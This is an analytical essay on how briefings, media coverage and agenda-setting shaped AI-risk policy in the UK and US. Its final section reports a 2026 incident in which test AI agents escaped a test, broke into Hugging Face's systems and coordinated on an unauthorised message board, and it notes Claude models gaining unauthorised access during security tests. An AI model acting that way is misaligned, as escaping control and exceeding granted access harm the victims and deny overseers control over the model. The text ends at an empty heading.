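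This is why ControlAI puts so much effort into early supporters. It also means a long list of supporters is weak evidence of what they believe, since the list can grow fivefold without anyone changing their mind. Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascades work similarly, and they can spread a false belief as easily as a true one.

García Martínez says this is roughly what happened. By her account, the first few supporters were very hard to find, and numbers then grew steadily with each briefing until the campaign had 40 to 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and the message spread "faster and faster". The published totals provide a rough check on her account. The last total is from Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

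| Date | UK supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23 (a third of those briefed) | García Martínez |
| December 2025 | Over 100 | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 110 | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Ahmed |

The campaign gained three or four supporters a month up to May 2025, then about 11 a month until December. García Martínez seems to have held fewer introductory briefings per month in the second period, so extra meetings with her don't explain the faster growth. But from the end of January to early May the campaign gained at most five supporters a month, and the July total was barely higher, though Ahmed may have repeated an old figure. Self-reinforcing growth should not slow so soon unless the campaign was running out of people willing to sign.

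Other factors could explain the faster growth in 2025. García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. People who attended early briefings may have taken months to decide. Constituents also sent over 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, mostly in the second half of the year, though the evaluators attribute only five to ten supporters to these emails.

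The claim that parliamentarians persuaded each other is the hardest to check. As the political scientist Adam Zelizer explains in LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), legislators take advice from colleagues who resemble them, so two friends may support the same cause because they already agreed. Zelizer got around this by giving research reports on bills to randomly chosen American state legislators and then studying their networks. He concluded that positions do spread between colleagues. That makes García Martínez's account plausible, but nobody has run a similar experiment in Westminster.

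### Getting lawmakers' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran a controlled experiment on AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email webinar invitations to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random, so the experiment can separate the effect of the message from the traits of the people who choose to hear it.

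Some emails told a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

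Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. The two were about equally effective. Ethical and economic framings also did equally well. These percentages are relative increases, so if 3% of offices responded to the control email, a 34% increase would raise that to only about 4%.

Engagement here meant clicking on a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. These actions come before any of the four outcomes and don't guarantee them. A legislator can click on a story about a wrongful arrest and learn nothing about AI. Stories may even reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

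Schiff and Schiff also found that offices in states without AI laws responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and resources. An advocate who emails every office will therefore mostly hear back from the better-staffed legislatures, although the others probably need the information more.

### Changing beliefs

How far should new evidence move a lawmaker who does pay attention? A common standard is Bayesian updating, which for a simple estimate works like this:

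new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new finding − old estimate)

The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the finding is more precise or the person was less sure beforehand. Suppose an official expects a school meals programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, then reads a study that found a rise of 4 points. If her old estimate and the study are equally precise, *k* is a half and she should move to 3. If the study is much less precise than her estimate, *k* might be a quarter, and she should move only to 2.5.

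In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared people with this standard. They recruited 400 participants, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant expected.

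Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. They also became overconfident, and their range of likely values was 31% narrower than it should have been. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers.

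If the same is true of AI, an official who hears that the median researcher gives a 10% chance of disaster will remember the 10% and forget how widely the answers vary. He may also take a reassuring safety test more seriously than an alarming one. But the good news in the experiment was about aid programmes, and we can't assume people treat news about danger the same way.

The bias towards good news may not be general. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, looked for it among 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, and didn't find it. The officials estimated the effect of a programme for young children, then learned what a study had found. On average, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

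#### A talk on extinction

The most direct evidence on beliefs about AI catastrophe comes from the Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, a moderator questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

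In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, participants' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies face few restrictions, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in big jumps. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

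Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. We would expect this pattern if a briefing helps people who don't know the arguments and does little for those who do. But participants rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk might well decide that she hadn't known much before.

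The study had no control group, and Soares is one of its two authors. People answered minutes after a persuasive talk, when some may have wanted to give the answer the speaker hoped for. They had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction. A legislator who reluctantly fits a briefing between two votes might react quite differently, and the Harvard audience might have answered differently a month later.

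### Changing what officials do

Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment that followed officials long enough to see whether they acted on research. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 national convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the towns to ask whether they sent such letters, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

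Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to come, so comparing mayors who attended with those who stayed away would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. An invitation raised the use of letters by about 4 percentage points. Among uninvited towns, 31.7% used letters. Assuming the session affected only the mayors who attended, the researchers estimate that attending raised the use of letters by 10.3 points, which is roughly the 4-point effect divided by the 37.9% attendance rate.

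That is a big effect for 45 minutes, but it is uncertain, with a margin of error from about zero to 21 points. The change in beliefs also lasted. When officials estimated how well the letters work, those in towns whose mayor had attended were about 20% closer to the research finding than the control group. This was true of tax officials who hadn't attended themselves.

Reminder letters are close to an ideal subject for a briefing because they are cheap and uncontroversial, several experiments had tested them, and a mayor can order them without asking anyone. Regulating superintelligence is expensive, controversial and untested, and a backbench MP convinced by a briefing cannot do it alone. One parliamentarian told García Martínez, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

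#### Experiments with legislators

The people Zelizer studied are closer to the position of an MP. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether briefings changed legislators' positions on real bills in a state legislature. Zelizer describes the method in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in an unnamed Southern state, he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator.

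This avoids the problem of who accepts a meeting, because everyone in the experiment had accepted one and the bills they heard about were chosen at random. Briefings made legislators 60% more likely than usual to cosponsor a bill, which means formally adding their names as backers. So a private briefing can lead to a legislative act, at least when a bill already exists and legislators need only add their names.

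Who gives the briefing seems to matter a lot. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This is discouraging for ControlAI, whose staff are advocates, and suggests that the same briefing might work better coming from a parliamentary library or a government testing institute.

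More support for a bill doesn't necessarily change the law either. *Talking Shops* (Zelizer 2022) found that discussing a bill at a meeting of a bipartisan caucus doubled legislators' support for it but rarely changed what happened to it.

ControlAI could run a test like these quite cheaply. It could list parliamentarians it has never contacted, invite a random half to a meeting now and leave the rest for six months. At the end of that period, it would count how many in each half, including those who turned down the meeting, had signed the statement, asked a question about superintelligence or backed an amendment. A short quiz would also measure knowledge, and a question about probability would measure belief. The test would delay reaching some possible supporters.

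### What happened in the UK Parliament

ControlAI's supporters have done more than sign a statement. According to García Martínez, MPs called for a ban on superintelligence during debates in December 2025. Peers discussed the subject in two House of Lords debates in January, one of them about an international moratorium, and repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans. Debates let lawmakers state their views publicly and require a minister to reply, but they do not change the law.

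The first attempt to change the law came on 18 March 2026, when MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help. The amendment, titled "Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models", would allow a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale loss of life or disruption to critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

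Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored the amendment. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who did. Some of the other signatories may have supported the amendment without adding their names, but signing a general statement is much easier than sponsoring a specific power. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluators wrote about it in May.

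Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill goes much further than the statement. It would ban the development of AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading the authorities. It would also restrict work that leads towards such systems, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have the government's support.

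ControlAI clearly influenced Sobel's two proposals, since it wrote one and helped to write the other. But a single willing MP can introduce a bill, so the proposals are very little evidence of how a briefing affects a typical parliamentarian, and no evidence of whether a majority would vote for them.

To get time for such a bill, ControlAI would have to persuade ministers, who control the parliamentary timetable, but it has mostly met backbenchers and peers. The evaluators counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. They point out that this isn't a fair comparison, because ControlAI was concentrating on Parliament. It has also briefed the prime minister's office.

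By July 2026 a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, welcomed the appointment when she spoke to Ahmed, but there is no evidence that the briefings led to it. She said success would mean formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. A minister could deliver that investment without restricting superintelligence.

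## How do the media help put AI risk on the government agenda?

News coverage could be a powerful way to get AI risk onto the government agenda, because a front-page story can reach all parliamentarians on the same morning, while ControlAI has to persuade them one meeting at a time. But political reporters mostly write about what politicians are already doing, so a burst of stories may result from official attention rather than cause it. Journalists and officials may also both be reacting to something else, such as the launch of ChatGPT.

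### Five accounts of political attention

A 1972 study by the communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw inspired over fifty years of research, according to poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026). *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) summarises their finding: the news media help to decide what people think about. If they are right, more stories about losing control of AI would lead more voters to consider the risk important, even without new research findings. That concern would affect the government only if politicians noticed it and wanted to please voters.

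The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that journalists rarely had much independent influence on the government's agenda: "The media report what is going on in government, by and large." In his account, an issue gets serious attention when officials see a problem, specialists have a policy ready, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because a new leader wants a cause. These conditions seldom coincide for long, so anyone who wants a new law has to move quickly. A frightening story about an AI agent would therefore have little effect if nobody had drafted a bill.

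Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy often stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, so they leave most subjects to small groups of specialists. When a problem attracts wider attention, outsiders quickly get involved and the old arrangements can collapse. If they are right, attention to AI will jump even when the technology improves steadily.

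Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem at the same time. An oil spill, for example, does obvious damage and gives people who already wanted stricter rules a reason to demand them. On this account, an AI accident with visible victims should lead to hearings much sooner than a long series of worrying test results.

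W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists match the range of opinions in their stories to the range they hear from powerful officials. Critics outside the government get little space when the main parties agree. If he is right, coverage of catastrophic AI risk will grow once politicians start arguing about it and shrink when they stop, whatever researchers discover. The American study of climate opinion supports him, since it found that coverage mostly followed politicians and the economy.

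Several of these accounts could be true at once. A focusing event might both attract reporters and give Kingdon's specialists a chance to promote their ideas. The accounts differ most sharply on whether coverage comes before or after official attention.

### Who moves first?

Researchers usually try to settle the order by counting. They might record the number of newspaper articles and parliamentary speeches about AI each week, then estimate an equation like this:

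speeches this week = *a* + *b* × speeches last week + *c* × articles last week

If *c* is clearly above zero, last week's articles help predict this week's speeches, even after allowing for how much politicians were already talking. Statisticians then say that articles "Granger-cause" speeches, after the economist Clive Granger. The researchers also test whether speeches predict articles.

Despite the name, this doesn't prove that one thing causes the other. Suppose a company announces on Monday that its new model can break into banks. Newspapers report it on Tuesday, and a committee holds a hearing two weeks later because witnesses need time to prepare. The articles came first and would help predict the hearing. But if the company had also phoned the committee's chair on Monday, the hearing might have happened even without the articles.

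Expectations can mislead researchers too. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) used this kind of test to argue that news coverage leads to American federal laws. However, a bill can spend months in Congress before it passes, and reporters write about it during that time, so coverage would come before the law even if no legislator read any of it.

The most direct test for AI is Schiff's (2024) *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. He collected 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI and 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter (now X) between 2017 and 2019. He also collected 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI.

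In weeks when the *Times* published an unusually high number of articles (one standard deviation more than normal), there were about 13% more messages from Congress. This amounts to less than one extra message a week from the whole of Congress. In weeks with an unusually high number of messages from Congress, the *Times* published 8.5% more articles. Both figures compare activity within the same week, so they can't show whether the articles or the messages came first.

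Schiff also built a model that used the previous two weeks of data from all three groups. In it, the newspaper's influence on Congress was small, and the margin of error included zero. Public messages predicted Congress's attention better, although people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters. For messages about ethics, a category that included safety, he found no statistically clear influence in any direction. He warns that outside events could have prompted both the articles and the messages.

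Studies of other subjects give the media a larger role. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) tracked 46 political issues on Twitter in 2013 and 2014. Attention from 36 large news outlets predicted later attention from Congress more strongly than the reverse. It also found that members of Congress mainly followed their own party's supporters. If that holds for AI, the growing fear of extinction among liberals should affect Democrats in Congress first. But the method also can't rule out that an unmeasured cause drove both the earlier and the later attention.

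*Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) reports similar tests on British MPs and journalists. Journalists clearly moved first on COVID. On Ukraine, the cost of living and Brexit, each group's activity helped predict the other's. The two groups may have influenced each other, or both may have been following the same events.

All these Twitter studies measure what politicians talk about, which is easier to change than what they do. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed 19 studies of media influence on politics. Almost half found a strong influence, while seven found a weak one or hardly any. The studies that found a strong influence counted speeches, press releases and other largely symbolic acts. Studies of legislation or spending found much less influence. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011), a later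 review, describes the same pattern.

Some features of AI should help journalists influence politicians. Walgrave and Van Aelst suggest that coverage matters more when an issue is new and politicians have no settled position on it. It also matters more when people can't observe the problem for themselves, and few legislators will ever watch a model misbehave in a test. But the two researchers also expect less influence from stories with many "ifs and mights" and no obvious solution, and an honest article about AI catastrophe will usually fit that description.

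### What the news says about AI risk

If journalists can influence priorities, it matters which dangers they write about. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into categories, with some articles belonging to several.

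| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control, human extinction | 7.2% |
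| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles on harms, or under 3% of all the AI articles collected. These figures appear to contradict the claim in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which argues against stringent AI rules, that existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks are downplayed. However, a simple count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page, and an average over almost three years can hide a few weeks of heavy coverage.

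The 7.2% doesn't cover every catastrophic risk either. An article about a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon would count under content safety, although many experts would call that a catastrophic risk. The researchers could also read only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because the rest were behind paywalls or their pages were missing. When they checked GPT-4o against their own judgements, it had put about 15% of the effects in a plainly wrong category.

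Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. This fits poorly with the simplest version of McCombs and Shaw's account, because fear of extinction has grown among American liberals and not among conservatives. The comparison is loose, since the outlets came from many countries and liberals may have become more worried after October 2024. But it suggests that the number of articles people see matters less than who is speaking in them.

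*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in six countries with academic papers on AI risk. Misuse was the second most common type of risk in the news and the third in the papers. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers but featured more prominently in the news. American polls also put fake videos near the top of people's worries. News coverage may have shaped those worries, or journalists may have written about what readers already feared.

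#### Tone and sources

News about AI became somewhat more alarming after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with at least one group of words that signal danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Words about warnings became about three times as common. That could mean journalists had become more alarmist, or equally that more scientists and executives were issuing warnings for them to report.

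Newspapers have reported worries about AI for years. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) shows a similar trend in *The Wall Street Journal*, where AI risk received little coverage before 2016 but has been a persistent topic since.

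Companies have long had a strong voice in this coverage. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of AI articles in six British news outlets before ChatGPT focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* found that more of the sources came from industry than from any other group. *Setting the AI Agenda* found that academics led the debate in Swedish newspaper opinion pieces after ChatGPT, while politicians were less prominent. This doesn't fit Bennett's account well, though opinion pages give outsiders more room than news pages do.

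Researchers have done less to explain why coverage peaks when it does. Product launches and laws clearly attract reporters. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* describes how the drafting of that law drew the attention of Spanish newspapers between 2020 and 2024. In this case coverage followed the official agenda, as Bennett would expect.

*The AI Regulation Agenda in Traditional Mass Media*, by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues, examined 8,608 articles from France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Stories about risk and ethics tended to favour strict rules, while stories about innovation tended to favour self-regulation. A shift towards risk stories would therefore expose readers to more calls for strict rules. The study didn't test whether the coverage influenced governments.

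### The alarm of 2023

Governments were working on AI before 2023. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government gathered between 2016 and 2020. But prime ministers began discussing the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023. The table lists the main events in order. Several of the American dates come from a timeline reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024).

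| Date in 2023 | Event | New technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | A much more capable model, with test results |
| 22 March | An open letter asks companies to pause training of more powerful models for six months | None of its own |
| Early May | The heads of four AI companies meet President Biden | None made public |
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM testify in the Senate | Testimony, but no major new test results |
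| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction | None, apart from the list of signatories |
| 7 June | The British government announces an AI safety summit | None |
| 21 June | Senate leader Chuck Schumer announces a framework for AI policy | None |
| September–December | Schumer hosts closed forums on AI for senators | Hard to judge from outside |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park | Mostly reviews of existing research |

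GPT-4, the biggest piece of technical evidence, came before most of the political activity. Judging by the timing, officials were either reacting late to it or reacting to something other than test results.

The extinction statement was a single sentence and contained no data, but anyone who thought that only cranks worried about extinction could now see that leading scientists and company heads had signed it. Each politician could also infer that the others had probably seen the same names.

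#### What the British polls can show

YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% around the time of the extinction statement. No other cause had become more popular since the previous poll.

The statement was in the headlines that week, but it may not have caused the increase. There had been no poll for 15 months, so the increase could have come earlier, after the release of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 or the pause letter. The British didn't become more fearful in general. The share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten, and far more people still chose nuclear war (55%) than AI.

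In another question in the same series, 64% of Britons in 2023 wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from 2022 and 37 points from 2016. Support had therefore grown by 17 points before ChatGPT existed. A researcher with only the last two polls might attribute a trend that began years earlier to the events of 2023.

In the United States, YouGov found no lasting rise in concern about extinction from the alarm of 2023. Concern was slightly lower in November, after the summit, than in April, before the statement.

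#### Did coverage move the governments?

Biden's meeting with the heads of AI companies and Altman's Senate testimony both came before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused them. The pause letter and months of stories about ChatGPT came before both events and could have caused them. But senators could also try ChatGPT themselves, and the White House could get information directly from the companies.

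The case for media influence looks stronger in Britain. The government announced its summit eight days after the extinction statement, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had told people worried by the reports that his government was looking at the danger "very carefully". The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity.

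Cheung's account is plausible, but media coverage was only one way a sense of crisis could reach ministers, and eight days is probably too short to plan an international summit. Kingdon's account helps explain why Britain acted when other countries had the same headlines. Sunak wanted to make his country the home of global AI safety regulation, so the alarm gave him a problem that suited his politics. Kuszynski (2023), in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, complained that the summit's focus on doomsday had pushed that ambition aside.

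*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. The launch did reach the public and officials at the same time. But ChatGPT was a popular product, not a disaster, and it drew attention to AI in general rather than to any particular danger. People could connect it with cheating in schools, lost jobs or extinction. Birkland's account therefore better explains why politicians started talking about AI than why some of them talked about extinction.

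Baumgartner and Jones's account fits the sudden increase in political activity, but it doesn't explain why the increase came in 2023 rather than 2021. Bennett's account fits least well, since the most prominent warnings came from scientists and companies rather than from a dispute among politicians. It may fit later coverage better, once reporters had hearings and a summit to report on.

The results also differed between the two countries. In Washington, most of the activity was talk. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and another on election deepfakes. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and the Bletchley summit led to the first International AI Safety Report. Politicians' alarm therefore led to much of the expert evidence that governments use today.

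### What the media demonstrably do

To show that coverage causes anything, researchers need to control when it appears. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White did this with 48 mostly small American outlets in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). Groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on a chosen subject, and the researchers picked the dates at random. People discussed the subject more in the weeks with articles, and because the dates were random, outside events could not explain the increase.

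The articles produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts in the surrounding policy area over a week. The researchers call this a 62.7% increase, but they compared the week's extra posts with a single day's posts. Measured against a whole week's posts, the increase is roughly 9%. That is still a large effect for a few small outlets and good evidence that journalists can get the public talking, but the experiment didn't measure whether any official acted in response.

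Walgrave and Van Aelst describe an older experiment in which policymakers who watched a television news report came to consider its subject more important and government action more urgent. In a Belgian survey, *Again, the almighty mass media?*, politicians and journalists also rated the media as important agenda setters, even compared with parties and interest groups. These ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment, because a politician can't easily know what she would have done if a story had never appeared.

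There is experimental evidence that coverage can increase public discussion and make officials see a subject as more urgent. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe. But the claim that coverage led governments to hold hearings, call a summit or write rules on AI still depends on the order of events and on what participants and observers said about them.

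Better data now exist for testing that claim. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) collects dated speeches about AI and work from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Researchers could compare these speeches with media coverage in each country, especially in weeks when an AI story broke in one country but not in its neighbours. This would rule out some events that could prompt both coverage and speeches, such as the release of a new model, which usually happens in many countries at once.

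An experiment like King's would be more convincing. Local newspapers could agree to publish well-sourced articles about AI risk in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers could count the questions local legislators asked over the following months. If legislators in areas with articles asked no more questions than legislators elsewhere, newspapers would probably have less power over the AI agenda than the events of 2023 suggest.

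## Why did Congress react to a resignation more than to the incident reports?

On 26 August 2026, investigators reported that about 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on another company's computers. Thirteen days later, a 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he had quit his job, and within three days dozens of members of Congress were demanding action on AI. He told them almost nothing new about what AI models could do. Lawmakers had been reacting to the incidents since July, and some of what they did in September probably had little to do with him, even though the timing makes it look as if they ignored the evidence and responded to the drama.

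### From the break-in to the investigators' report

In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the break-in was by its own models, which it had been testing. This was the most important new fact of the summer, because a leading company's agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident was weaker evidence about how the versions it sells would behave.

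Some members of Congress responded within two days. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Six House members from both parties proposed a second bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner spoke to OpenAI employees. He had already called for government testing of such models before the disclosure.

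On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. The problem therefore extended beyond one company. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

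The next day the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Campaigners were also pressing Congress. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) had called the attack a "watershed moment" two days earlier.

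On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, asked the Speaker to hold hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. They wrote that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". That day, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Senator Bernie Sanders separately called on three AI companies to pause development of new models.

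The reports of 26 August showed that the attack was much larger than OpenAI had first disclosed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot. But she and her two colleagues had spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity.

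Congress's first response to these findings was modest. On 2 September, Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company still hadn't released its logs. He also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had guardrails that could prevent another such incident. The same week, Lieu and another Democrat, Bill Foster, met their party's House leader to discuss a select committee on AI, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

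### The resignation and the week that followed

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. On 8 September he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

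Coxon's testimony about what insiders believe is a kind of evidence, but he revealed no company secrets and rejects the label of whistleblower. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that it would have to later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. In the same reply, he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some researchers had given estimates that high for years, but it was much more unusual for a senior employee to say publicly that his own company had no plan.

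The next day, Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency to regulate AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress. Senator Chris Van Hollen urged talks with China. Sanders and Casar said they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Amy Klobuchar promoted a bill she was preparing on nuclear and biological threats from AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also hoped to advance it. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats.

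On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The essay mattered as a sign of what rival executives might accept. But Amodei had already joined more than 1,100 tech employees that summer in signing a letter that asked the US government to support international work on managing the pace of AI.

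Sanders had meanwhile invited senators to an hour-long private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Cotra, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Cotra could explain the attack better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, so senators who came could question an investigator directly. But the list included no one from the big AI companies and no prominent sceptic.

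### Counting the reaction

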